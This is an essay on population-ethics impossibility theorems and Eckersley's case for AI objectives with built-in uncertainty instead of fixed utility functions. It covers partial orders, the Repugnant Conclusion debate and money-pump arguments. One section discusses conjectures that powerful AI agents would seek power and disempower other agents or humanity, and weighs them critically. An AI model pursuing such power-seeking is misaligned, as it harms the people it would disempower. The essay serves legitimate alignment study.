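# Do impossibility theorems in population ethics count against fixed AI objectives?

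## The argument from population ethics to AI without a utility function

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will ever live, who they will be and how well their lives will go. A couple deciding whether to have another child faces such a choice, and so does a government whose climate policy will change how many people the Earth can sustain. The subject's central concept is a population axiology, which is a ranking of possible populations by how good they are. These populations may differ in both size and welfare. Welfare here means how well a whole life goes for the person who lives it, and philosophers usually set its zero point where a life becomes worth living.

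Philosophers have proposed many such rankings, and *Population axiology*, a survey by Greaves, raises a serious objection to each. There may be no better ranking to find, because several authors have proved impossibility theorems. An impossibility theorem here is a proof that no population axiology meets all of a given list of adequacy conditions, which are plausible requirements for a ranking of populations. Anyone who adopts a ranking must therefore give up at least one condition on the list, and experts disagree about which.

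In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley applied these results to AI. He argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function, and that their objectives should instead contain explicit uncertainty.

### Complete rankings and partial orders

A ranking is complete if, of any two outcomes, one is better or both are equally good. A utility function gives a complete ranking because it assigns every outcome a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An AI system has a fixed objective if it pursues a utility function or other complete ranking without doubting that it is correct.

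Unlike a complete order, a partial order may leave some pairs of outcomes incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. It is still transitive, so if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. A small improvement shows the difference between incomparable and equal. If a life in music and a life in law are equally good for someone, a slightly higher salary in law makes law better, but if they are incomparable, they may remain so after the raise.

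### Three populations and a cycle

The simplest impossibility result needs only three populations. It derives from the philosopher Derek Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. The version below follows Arrhenius (2022), *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, with numbers added for illustration. The sign ∪ combines two groups into one population, so A′∪B consists of the ten people of A′ and the 990 people of B.

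| Population | People and welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 90 | 900 | 90 |
| A′∪B | 10 at 91 and 990 at 1 | 1,900 | 1.9 |
| C | 1,000 at 2 | 2,000 | 2 |

In the move from A to A′∪B, the ten best-off people gain a point each, and 990 others come into existence with lives barely worth living. Under the Dominance Addition condition, if everyone in one population is worse off than everyone in another of the same size, the first population is worse than the second plus any number of extra lives with positive welfare. So A′∪B is better than A.

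C has the same number of people as A′∪B, 1,000, but welfare is equal in C and the average is 2 instead of 1.9. Non-Anti-Egalitarianism is the condition that a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare, so it implies that C is better than A′∪B.

That leaves C and A. Everyone in C has a life barely worth living, and everyone in A has an excellent one. Many people judge A better, and the condition called Quality expresses this judgement: at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is better than any population with very low positive welfare. Quality guarantees only that some such population exists, so the example assumes that ten people at 90 is one. A reader who finds ten people too few can multiply every headcount by a million without changing either of the other comparisons.

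The three judgements form a cycle: A′∪B is better than A, C is better than A′∪B, and A is better than C. By transitivity the first two imply that C is better than A, which contradicts the third.

Familiar theories avoid the cycle by rejecting one of the rankings that form it. Totalism ranks populations by total welfare, so it puts C first and entails the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit's name for the claim that for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Averagism ranks populations by average welfare, so it puts A above C, but it also puts A′∪B last, below a population whose best-off members are at 90 rather than 91.

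### Arrhenius's theorem of 2000

Someone might shrug at this cycle and drop Dominance Addition. Plenty of philosophers have doubts about adding people who are much worse off than everyone else, even when the added lives are worth living. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, closed off that reply by proving a theorem without any such condition. No population axiology, he showed, meets all six of these requirements:

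- **Dominance.** Of two populations of the same size, if everyone in the first has higher welfare than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- **Addition.** If adding a group of people who are worse off than the existing population makes things worse, then adding a larger group who are worse off still is at least as bad.
- **Minimal Non-Extreme Priority.** For some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one person slightly below zero is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.
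- **No Repugnant Conclusion.**
- **No Sadistic Conclusion.** Adding people with negative welfare is never better than adding people with positive welfare.
- **No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.** A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

The proof assumes a complete ranking, a point on which the case for partial orders will turn.

Eckersley relies mainly on this theorem, though he restates it loosely. He replaces the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion with the "Very" Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, which says that every perfectly equal population of two or more people with positive welfare is worse than some less equal population with lower average welfare. A ranking could avoid that conclusion and still favour inequality in a few cases, so his version of the theorem is stronger than the one Arrhenius proved in 2000. The difference does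 little to weaken his argument, which needs only one valid theorem of this kind.

### From the theorem to AI design

Laid out premise by premise, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some AI systems make, or will make, high-stakes decisions about people's lives, their welfare and whether they come to exist.
2. A system with a utility function, or an equivalent such as a reward function or loss function, applies a complete ranking to the outcomes of those decisions.
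3. Every complete ranking of populations violates at least one condition that rests on a strong ethical intuition.
4. Given present uncertainty and political disagreement, it would be irresponsible to choose one of those violations and build it into such a system.
5. Such systems should therefore not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense.

For the first premise, Eckersley relies on systems that would routinely weigh lives. Autonomous weapons would trade off threats to combatants and civilians on both sides. Software that allocates doctors' time, laboratory tests and money in a health service makes trade-offs, openly or not, between the life span, quality of life and fertility of many people. Risk scores in criminal justice involve a trade-off between danger to the public and the harm that prison does to defendants and their families. He also includes open-ended autonomous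 AI that acts without its designers' input. He does not rely on the most common example, the self-driving car that must choose whom to hit. Cars that foresee such a dilemma accurately and yet could not have avoided it will be very rare, and engineers have the more urgent problem of recognising pedestrians from noisy data.

Eckersley also extends the argument to rigidly rule-based bureaucracies, since a fixed formula raises the same difficulty whether a clerk or a computer applies it. Britain's National Health Service uses the quality-adjusted life year, which weights each year of life gained by how good that year is. The US Environmental Protection Agency puts a price on a statistical life, based on what people would pay to avoid small risks. He thinks the impossibility theorems apply to both metrics. For example, a planner who added up quality-adjusted life years, including those of people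 not yet born, would favour C over A in the table for the same reason that totalism does. Planners seldom know which population will result from a decision, and *Population ethics under risk* (Arrhenius and Stefánsson, 2025) examines how to rank such uncertain prospects.

The premise that every complete ranking has an unacceptable implication comes from ethics, but Eckersley's explanation for it applies more widely. He traces the theorems to a conflict between raising total welfare, raising average welfare and avoiding suffering. He expects similar results wherever a system must pursue aims that can't be reduced to one another, such as freedom and knowledge, and he points to impossibility results already proved about fairness in automated decisions. *Mission Impossible* (2026), a more recent paper on language models, argues that universal moral alignment is impossible because of disagreement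 in real-world moral data, without relying on population ethics.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. The theorem shows only that every complete ranking violates at least one plausible ethical condition. It does not show that every such violation is unacceptable, or that a designer may not choose the ranking with the least serious one. Eckersley also needs the claim that nobody is yet in a position to make that choice on everyone's behalf.

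Eckersley considers five responses to the theorems. The first, "small-scale evasion", is that present systems affect too little for the theorems to matter. He answers that the same tensions already arise in the decisions of bureaucracies and decision-support tools, which their users are often too slow to question. A second response appeals to value learning, in which an AI infers what to pursue from human choices or feedback. He answers that if the system ends up with a utility function, the theorems apply to that function however the system acquired it.

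"Theory normalization" means looking for a better trade-off between the conflicting aims, for example by setting an exchange rate between total and average welfare or by giving moral theories votes in an imagined parliament. Eckersley objects that a rate that seems sensible for today's population may let one aim swamp the other in a much larger one, and that the theorems still apply to all of these methods. Another option is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley answers that this would at present be irresponsible, which is the argument's fourth premise. He favours treating an impossibility theorem as evidence of uncertainty and writing that uncertainty into the objective.

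### How much uncertainty the theorems require

Eckersley offers two ways of writing it in, and proves for each a minimum amount of uncertainty.

One way is to replace the complete ranking with a partial order. When a condition requires x to be better than y, the order can then leave the two incomparable, which is a milder failure than ranking y above x. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction" of the condition. His first theorem shows that if a partial order reverses no link of a cycle, it must leave at least two links incomparable.

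To prove this, let the conditions require w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ wₙ, where ≤ means "is no better than", and let a last condition close the cycle by requiring wₙ ≤ w₁. Suppose that only this last link is incomparable. The other links hold, so transitivity gives w₁ ≤ wₙ, which makes w₁ and wₙ comparable and contradicts the supposition. Any link in the cycle could be treated as the last, so the same reasoning applies to each.

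In the example, an order that keeps "A′∪B better than A" and "C better than A′∪B" must rank C above A, which violates Quality outright. To avoid reversing any of the three original judgements, the order must leave at least two of them undecided. It could, for example, keep C above A′∪B and leave A incomparable with both. Non-Anti-Egalitarianism is then satisfied, while Dominance Addition and Quality are each only uncertainly satisfied. This partial order reverses none of the original judgements but keeps only one, whereas totalism keeps two and reverses the third.

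The theorem fits cycles in which each link follows from a single condition, as it does here. In Arrhenius's proof from 2000, one comparison instead comes from a separate argument by contradiction that uses several conditions and completeness, so counting the uncertain links takes more care.

A partial order also leaves open what a machine should do when its best options are incomparable. Eckersley lists several policies: do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He thinks none is ideal but some are workable, depending on the application. Later papers support incomplete preferences on different grounds. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites him in support of AI that faithfully represents the gaps in human preferences, since a system without such gaps might steer people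 towards outcomes they have not yet decided to prefer. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) base their case for uncertain and incomplete preferences on a game in which a machine must learn what a person wants.

The other way is to use an uncertain ordering, which is a probability distribution over complete rankings. Eckersley proves that for a cycle of n steps, at least one condition must fail with probability 1/n or more. Every complete ranking in the distribution is transitive, so each breaks at least one of the n links. The probabilities that the individual links fail therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/n or more.

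With three links the minimum is one third, and a distribution over three rankings attains it.

| Ranking, best first | Probability | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| C, A′∪B, A | 1/3 | Quality |
| A′∪B, A, C | 1/3 | Non-Anti-Egalitarianism |
| A, C, A′∪B | 1/3 | Dominance Addition |

Totalism gives the ranking in the top row, geometrism the one in the middle row and averagism the one in the bottom row. The philosopher Theodore Sider devised geometrism as a counterexample and did not endorse it himself. It orders people with positive welfare from best off to worst off and gives each less weight than the one before. If each person has nine tenths of the previous person's weight, A scores about 586, A′∪B about 596 and C only 20. The distribution could therefore describe someone who thinks the three theories are equally likely to be true.

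Each condition now holds with probability two thirds, but the cycle remains. A′∪B is better than A, C is better than A′∪B, and A is better than C, each with probability two thirds. A machine that compared options in pairs and always took the one more likely to be better would keep switching among the three. An uncertain ordering needs a further rule before it can guide action.

The same counting argument applies to Arrhenius's 2000 theorem, however it is proved. Every complete ranking violates at least one of his six conditions, so under any uncertain ordering at least one particular condition is violated with a probability of one sixth or more.

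### Two conjectures about power

Eckersley ends by suggesting that certainty about objectives may itself be what makes powerful agents dangerous to others. He offers two conjectures without proving either. The first, "totalitarian convergence", is that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended, always favouring more of something, will in all or almost all cases adopt the sub-goal of disabling or disempowering other agents. The second, "pluralistic non-convergence", is that powerful agents whose objectives are uncertain will not adopt that sub-goal unless those other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

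The first conjecture draws on the older idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because it helps with almost any final goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in this for agents that maximise expected utility. He also proves that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, so the tendency may predict little, except where the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical, arguing that an agent may find power useful and still not take it at others' expense, just as most people could use more money but do not rob banks. He concludes that the leading arguments and theorems fail to show that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering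 humanity. Neither author supports a claim as strong as "all or almost all cases".

Instrumental convergence is also a problem for the second conjecture. If power is useful for a wide range of goals, it should also be useful to an agent that is unsure which goal is right. A machine that assigned a probability of one third to each ranking in the table would have a reason to secure the means of producing A, A′∪B or C, whichever turned out to be best, and other agents might obstruct it. Whether it acted on that reason would depend on its rule for choosing under uncertainty, which Eckersley does not specify.

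## The 2021 joint statement on the Repugnant Conclusion

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argued that it would at present be irresponsible to accept any of the unwelcome conclusions in Arrhenius's 2000 theorem. Three years later, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers published a joint statement on the most famous of these, the Repugnant Conclusion. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021) holds that a theory can entail this conclusion and still be adequate. That would reopen the search for a complete ranking, because totalism meets every condition of the 2000 theorem except the one that forbids the Repugnant Conclusion.

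### The agreement and the reasons for it

The signatories agree on three points.

1. The fact that a theory entails the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to show that the theory is inadequate. Equivalently, avoiding the conclusion is not a necessary condition for a minimally adequate population axiology.
2. Many plausible principles imply the conclusion, but this is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent. There may be other reasons for moral scepticism.
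3. Other properties of a theory matter as well, and may prove decisive.

As a group, the signatories neither endorse nor oppose the Repugnant Conclusion or totalism, and they take no position on population policy. They also leave open whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable, so a signatory may consider it a serious objection to totalism without treating it as decisive. Late in his career, Parfit called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible, though the signatories grant that he might never have agreed with their view.

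They disagree about the reasons. Some believe that the Repugnant Conclusion is true, some are unsure but think the answer matters little, and some doubt that it makes sense. Each endorses at least one of five arguments, and some reject one or more of the others.

One argument is that the intuition against the conclusion may be unreliable. People can't picture very large numbers, and they are bad at recognizing when many small goods add up to a large one. They may also imagine themselves as members of the populations they compare, or mistake a life barely worth living for a bad life.

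Another is that the impossibility theorems can serve as arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, builds a proof of it from the same two steps that lead from A to A′∪B to C in the three-population example. He defends the first step with the general principle that one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would prefer it out of self-interest. The original ten people would prefer A′∪B to A, and so would the newcomers, who would rather have lives worth living than none. Huemer is more confident in such principles than in the intuition against the conclusion, so he gives up the intuition.

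Supporters of this second argument add that rival theories have similar implications when the comparison includes people whom the choice does not affect, such as people who lived in the past. Suppose that 1,000 past people had a welfare of 0. Adding ten people at 90 raises the average to about 0.89, while adding 10,000 people at 1 raises it to about 0.91. Averagism therefore implies that it is better to add the 10,000 lives barely worth living. Spears and Budolfson note in *Repugnant conclusions* (2021) that economists and philosophers nevertheless usually list averagism among the theories that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

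A third argument is that a theory may entail the conclusion yet never recommend anything repugnant in practice, because the vast population the conclusion requires may be unrealistic. Other signatories doubt that "a life worth living" has a meaning independent of a particular context or a full ranking of populations, which would leave the conclusion ill-defined. The last argument appeals to person-affecting views, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people. If a life barely worth living is the best that each member of the large population could have had, such a view may give no reason to prefer the small population.

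### Signatures as evidence

In online discussion, readers objected to the statement as a form of argument, saying that it mostly repeats published arguments and adds the weight of well-known names, which can put social pressure on anyone who still finds the conclusion repugnant. Nobody had surveyed the field, so thirty equally prominent researchers might have been willing to sign an opposing statement. Dean Spears, the statement's corresponding author, replied that it takes a substantive position in population ethics, beyond calling for less attention to one problem. He added that joint papers are normal in a field that economists share with philosophers, especially where it touches on climate policy.

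The critics are right that the signatures don't show how opinion is divided. *Population ethics and conflict-of-value imprecision* reports that most philosophers seem to share Parfit's original view that the Repugnant Conclusion is unacceptable. Baker (2024) objects to the statement in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, observing that many still believe a theory must avoid the conclusion. But Eckersley's argument depends on whether experts disagree, and the statement is good evidence that they do.

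Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, also cites the joint statement as evidence of controversy, and defends something close to its second point. Arrhenius had suggested that if carefully considered moral beliefs contradict one another, perhaps no moral theory can be justified. Moberger responds with the example of a lottery with a trillion tickets and exactly one winner. It is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. Those beliefs can't all be true, but anyone who holds them is still extremely good at identifying losing tickets. Similarly, at least one adequacy condition must be false, but it may be nearly true, with a few odd counterexamples.

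### From an adequate theory to a machine's objective

If avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is optional, Eckersley can't argue from the 2000 theorem alone that every complete ranking is unacceptable. He can still rely on his fourth premise, that building in a contested choice without consensus is irresponsible, and he cites Huemer's paper as an example of the approach he rejects.

The signatories' claim is weaker than a designer would need. A theory can survive one objection and still be false, so their agreement only keeps totalism among the candidates. Even if totalism were true, a machine that pursued it could do great harm by misjudging people's welfare. It would need a number for the zero point, the level of welfare above which an extra life counts as a gain. One proposed test is to ask whether it would be all right to create a person, considering only that person's own welfare. Some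 philosophers use this test and put the zero point well above an income of two dollars a day, but someone else could reasonably judge that an ordinary life on that income passes. If the zero point were wrong, the machine would count gains as losses for every life near it, and across millions of lives this error could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

Eckersley's reply also has a weakness, because consensus is rare in ethics and a system that leaves a contested question undecided will still act in one way or another. A health service, for example, has to divide its budget whether or not philosophers agree.

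### Arrhenius's weaker condition

In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) gives a different answer to people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion. He replaces the condition that forbids it with one that is harder to give up. He begins with the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is the claim that for any perfectly equal population with very high welfare, and any number of people with very negative welfare, some population made up of those suffering people and many others with lives barely worth living would be better than the equal population.

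Totalism entails this as well. Ten people at 90 have a total welfare of 900. Ten people at −90 together with 1,801 people at 1 have a total of 901, so totalism ranks the second population higher. Enough extra lives at 1 would outweigh any amount of suffering in this way. Someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one, for example by giving suffering more weight than happiness.

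The theorem uses a condition slightly stronger than avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion, called Weak Quality Addition, and four others. In informal terms they are:

- **Egalitarian Dominance.** A perfectly equal population is better than any population of the same size in which everyone is worse off.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** Raising enough people from very low positive welfare to very high welfare makes up for a slight loss to one person.
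- **Non-Elitism.** Lowering one better-off person slightly is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to the same level.
- **Weak Non-Sadism.** For some number of lives at some negative level, adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives.
- **Weak Quality Addition.** Whoever exists already, adding some group of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some group of terrible lives plus any number of lives barely worth living.

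No population axiology meets all five. The core of the proof is a cycle of five populations.

| Population | Condition that makes it at least as good as the next |
|---|---|
| 1. Many excellent lives and some terrible ones | General Non-Extreme Priority |
| 2. Fewer excellent lives and some lives barely worth living | Weak Quality Addition, with General Non-Extreme Priority |
| 3. A vast number of equally good lives, all barely worth living | Egalitarian Dominance, which makes it strictly better |
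| 4. The same number of lives, all slightly worse | Non-Elitism |
| 5. The excellent lives from population 1 and a vast number of lives at the lowest positive level | Weak Non-Sadism, which leads back to population 1 |

Population 3 is better than population 4, but the table's comparisons from 4 through 5, 1 and 2 to 3 imply that population 4 is at least as good as population 3. Arrhenius does not assume completeness here, so a partial order can't satisfy all five conditions either.

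Totalism fails Weak Quality Addition and meets the other four conditions. The joint statement does not mention the Very Repugnant Conclusion, so a designer who adopted totalism because of the statement would still have to defend accepting any amount of agony in exchange for enough lives barely worth living. Others would drop a different condition. An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering denies that making happy people happier can make up for someone else's negative welfare, and concludes that Arrhenius's theorems are no problem for views like the writer's.

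### Carlson's objection

The proof also assumes that a finite series of slight steps connects any two welfare levels. General Non-Extreme Priority and Non-Elitism each involve only a slight loss for one person, so Arrhenius applies them repeatedly to cover large differences. Carlson (2015) argues in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* that the assumption may be false.

Parfit thought that a century of ecstasy would be better for him than an endless life with no pleasures except muzak and potatoes, even though every day of the endless life would have some constant value. Carlson models views of this kind by representing the higher and lower goods in a life as a pair of numbers (h, l). He compares lives by h first and uses l only to break ties. In this model, lives barely worth living contain only lower goods.

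Carlson's non-Archimedean totalism ranks populations by total h, using total l to break ties, and meets all five conditions. Weak Quality Addition holds, for instance, because excellent lives raise h, terrible lives reduce it and lives barely worth living leave it unchanged. The theory also avoids the three-population cycle. If only lives at 90 and above contain higher goods, C contains none and has a lower average than A′∪B, so Non-Anti-Egalitarianism no longer implies that C is better than A′∪B.

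This seriously challenges Eckersley's premise that every complete ranking violates a strong intuition, because Carlson's ranking can be complete. But the ranking may not help an engineer who wants a utility function. If both sorts of good can take any real value, no assignment of single numbers reproduces the ranking. Each value of h would need its own interval of numbers to fit the different values of l, and the number line does not have enough separate intervals for every real value of h.

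The theory also has an ethical implication that is hard to believe. Baker imagines a finite series of lives that contain nothing but pain, from a long life of agony to a single second of barely noticeable pain. Each life is either half a second shorter than the one before or very slightly less painful. Suppose that enough lives of agony are worse than any number of the mildest lives. Given some simple assumptions about adding lives, Baker proves that at some point in the series, ten billion of the milder lives would be no worse than one of the harsher lives just before them, even though the two kinds of life are so alike.

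Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* (2021), restores the theorem by introducing risk. Even if no series of slight steps leads from an excellent life to a mediocre one, the probability of falling from one to the other can rise in arbitrarily small steps. Thornley's conditions require only that benefits to enough other people make up for some tiny increase in one person's risk of a loss, which could be as small as one in 10¹⁰⁰. If the increase is 1/k, applying the condition k times raises the risk from zero to certainty, and transitivity then gives the original condition.

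Non-Archimedean totalism must reject one of these risky conditions. It implies, for example, that no quantity of lower goods could justify even that increase in the risk of losing a higher good. Every real choice that affects population has an uncertain outcome, so Thornley's version is the one that matters for a working system.

### All possible populations and the choices a system faces

The theorems concern rankings of all possible populations. Arrhenius assumes that for any number n and any welfare level, a population of n people at that level is possible. His proof then chooses groups large enough for each condition to apply, with no upper limit on their size. So the theorem does not by itself show that a ranking of feasible populations must violate a condition. This supports the signatories' practical argument that theories which entail the Repugnant Conclusion may agree with theories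 which avoid it in every decision anyone will face. They cite Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics*, which questions a common assumption about how much climate policy depends on population ethics.

Eckersley again answers that small decisions already raise the same tensions. He adds that people often miss important ethical principles, and that a series of their decisions can do harm in proportion to their power.

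A health service might use software to decide whether a fixed sum pays for intensive care that gives ten patients 40 more healthy years each, or for fertility treatment that leads to eight births, with 75 healthy years for each child. If the software adds up all healthy years, it funds fertility treatment, which provides 600 compared with 400 for intensive care. If it counts only people who already exist, it funds intensive care. Eckersley is right that a modest decision can depend on population ethics, and that whoever writes the objective takes a side on a contested question.

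But the theorems add little to this example. Nobody in it has a terrible life or one barely worth living, and two options can't form a cycle. Totalism can rank them without violating any of Arrhenius's conditions. The difficulty is ordinary moral disagreement, which would remain without the theorems.

Eckersley's point about chains of decisions is stronger. A system that influenced a country's births and incomes for decades could move from A towards A′∪B by small steps, each of which benefited everyone alive and added a few lives worth living. It could then reach C by redistribution, without any single step looking alarming. Hospital software that only chooses treatments from a list cannot do this, and its designers can test its ranking on the budgets it is likely to receive.

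The open-ended autonomous AI in Eckersley's examples would be much harder to test this way. Moberger's suggestion that the conditions are nearly true is less reassuring for such a system, because if it searches widely for the highest-scoring outcome, it may find the rare cases in which its ranking is wrong.

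## An agent with partially ordered preferences

As a remedy, Eckersley proposes leaving some pairs of populations unranked in a machine's objective. This could fail if the impossibility theorems also apply to partial orders, or if a machine with gaps in its preferences would, in practice, choose badly by its own standards.

### Theorems that allow incomparable populations

Arrhenius's theorem of 2000 does not rule out partially ordered preferences. One of its conditions forbids the Repugnant Conclusion, so for some population of excellent lives, no population of lives barely worth living is better. The proof depends on the stronger claim that this excellent population is at least as good as every population of lives barely worth living. That claim follows if the ranking is complete, but in a partial order the populations may be incomparable, and then the proof fails. Arrhenius concedes this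 but doubts that it helps.

Arrhenius's theorem is about rankings based on welfare alone, so he asks what about welfare could make two populations incomparable. The obvious candidate is that nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's. That would leave far too many populations unranked, and it leads to impossibility results like the one Kenneth Arrow proved about social choice, which arise even when the number of people is fixed. If welfare is comparable between people, it is hard to see why excellent lives should be incomparable with lives barely worth living. Other values might make some populations incomparable, since there may be no way to weigh liberty against welfare. But Arrhenius can restrict his conditions to populations that are equal in liberty and every other value of this kind.

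Arrhenius had also proved a theorem without assuming completeness, in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (1999). He assumes only that the ranking is transitive and that every population is at least as good as itself, and shows that no such ranking meets all five of his conditions. The table shows the cycle behind the proof, with numbers added for illustration. Lives at 1, 2 or 3 are barely worth living, and a life at −1 is slightly worse than neutral.

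| Population | Condition that makes it at least as good as the next |
|---|---|
| 20 people at 90 and one at −1 | Minimal Non-Extreme Priority: lifting one person from just below zero does not make up for lowering enough people (here ten) from excellent lives to lives barely worth living |
| 10 at 90 and 11 at 3 | Quality Addition: adding some group of excellent lives (here ten) is at least as good as adding any number of lives barely worth living |
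| 2,020 at 3 | Egalitarian Dominance, which makes it strictly better: everyone is better off than in the next population, which is the same size |
| 2,020 at 2 | Minimal Inequality Aversion: gains for enough of the worst off (here 2,000) make up for losses to the best off, if everyone ends up equal |
| 20 at 90 and 2,000 at 1 | Non-Sadism: adding people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding people with negative welfare, which leads back to the top row |

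Totalism breaks this cycle at Quality Addition, because total welfare is 933 in the second row and 6,060 in the third. A partial order has to break it somewhere too, and whether it violates a condition by doing so depends on how the conditions are worded. If two populations are incomparable, neither is worse than the other, but neither is at least as good as the other. Incomparability can therefore satisfy a condition that rules out a particular ranking of two populations, but not one that requires a ranking, as all the 1999 conditions do.

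The two versions of the condition about sadism show the difference. In 2000 Arrhenius required only that adding people with negative welfare is never better than adding people with positive welfare. A ranking can meet that requirement by treating the two additions as incomparable, as does a principle he mentions from Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, but it would still fail Non-Sadism, the 1999 version. Most people who object to the Sadistic Conclusion would hardly be content with a ranking that treats creating happy people and creating miserable ones as incomparable, so the 1999 wording seems closer to what they believe. The Repugnant Conclusion is less clear-cut, since someone might be satisfied if the vast population were merely not better.

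What Eckersley calls "uncertain satisfaction" thus amounts to failing a condition without reversing it. A partial order that reverses none of the comparisons in the table must leave at least two of them open, as in the three-population cycle. This may still be the least bad option, because a machine that leaves a comparison open is probably safer than one that is confidently wrong about it.

### Parfit's reason for gaps

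Late in his life, Parfit proposed the kind of reason for incomparability that Arrhenius had asked for. He thought some things are only imprecisely comparable. For example, Einstein may have been neither a greater nor a lesser genius than Mozart, and Mozart neither greater nor lesser than Niels Bohr, although Einstein was greater than Bohr. Parfit expected comparisons between populations to be similarly imprecise when the quality of the best things in life conflicts with the quantity of welfare.

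Imprecise comparability would block a familiar route to the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument uses a series of populations, each much larger than the one before but with slightly lower welfare. If each is better than the one before, transitivity makes the final population, with lives barely worth living, better than the first. If neighbouring populations are only imprecisely comparable, transitivity implies nothing about how the first and final populations compare, and the first can still be better.

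In *Population ethics and conflict-of-value imprecision*, Arrhenius argues that Parfit's proposal covers too few cases. A life barely worth living can still contain the best things, for example if sixty splendid years are followed by twenty of horrible suffering. A series that ends in such lives involves no loss in the quality of the best things, so Parfit's conflict of values does not arise, and the Repugnant Conclusion follows for a population of these lives. By Egalitarian Dominance, a population of the same size whose members have dull but slightly better lives overall is better still, so Parfit can't avoid the version of the conclusion that troubled him most.

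Arrhenius also points to Non-Elitism, which compares a slight loss for one well-off person with gains at least as large for many worse-off people. A conflict of values is hard to find there, and even if there were one, the comparison should become clear once enough people gain. So Parfit has a good reason for some gaps, but not for all the gaps a partial order would need.

### A money pump made of populations

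Suppose a planning system has adopted a partial order, and its current plan will produce population A from the three-population example, ten people at 90. It regards A as incomparable with C, 1,000 people at 2. It also regards C as incomparable with A−, the same ten people at 89, because a one-point difference in welfare is too small to settle such a difficult comparison. It ranks A above A−.

Someone offers the system C in place of A, and it accepts because C is not worse. They then offer A− in place of C, and it accepts for the same reason. The system now has A−, in which everyone is worse off than in A. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each allowed by an agent's preferences, that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept. If the system had regarded A and C as equally good, it would have ranked C above A− and refused the second trade.

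Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, discusses a case with this structure but does not base his argument on it. The agent might refuse the second trade, so an exploiter can't rely on the scheme. A far-sighted agent can also protect itself by refusing the first trade, since accepting might lead to A− and can't lead to anything better than A. Gustafsson therefore designed a longer series of trades in which this caution causes the loss. The version below uses populations.

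| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 people at 89 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | 10 people at 88 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | 1,000 people at 2 | Offer 4 |
| 4 | 1,000 people at 1 | 10 people at 90 |

Assume that the agent knows all four offers in advance, regards every population of ten in the table as incomparable with every population of 1,000, and reasons backwards from the last offer. It might accept or refuse offer 4. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks ending with 1,000 people at 1, which is worse than the 1,000 at 2 it would get by accepting, and can't lead to anything better than 1,000 at 2. So it would accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between ten people at 88 and 1,000 at 2, and the agent might choose either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks ending with ten people at 88, and can't lead to anything better than the ten at 89 it would get by accepting. So the agent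 accepts offer 1, although refusing every offer would have kept all ten people at 90.

Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences. His argument depends on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which holds that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still available, not on those the agent gave up earlier. Without this principle, the agent could refuse offer 4 because it had just turned down something better, 1,000 people at 2. Refusing offer 3 would then carry no risk, and the backward reasoning would never start.

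### A rule that remembers

Writers on AI safety have often used money pumps in coherence arguments. These arguments hold that capable agents will act as expected-utility maximisers, because agents that don't will choose options they themselves consider worse. An expected-utility maximiser picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability, so it must have complete preferences. If a coherence argument succeeded, a sufficiently capable machine would not keep Eckersley's partial order.

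Elliott Thornley, who also proved the impossibility theorem about risk, replied that no theorem supports this argument. The best-known candidate, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four axioms, including completeness. The theorem does not involve dominated choices, which are choices of an option worse than another available one. Another candidate, the complete class theorem, does concern dominated choices but assumes complete preferences. Money-pump arguments such as Gustafsson's are not theorems, because they rest on assumptions that someone may reasonably deny.

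Thornley denies that a capable agent must ignore what it has turned down. It could follow the rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. The planning system that gave up A for C would then refuse A− and keep C. In the series of four offers, it could safely refuse all four, because at each stage the rule would exclude the worse version of whatever it had just refused.

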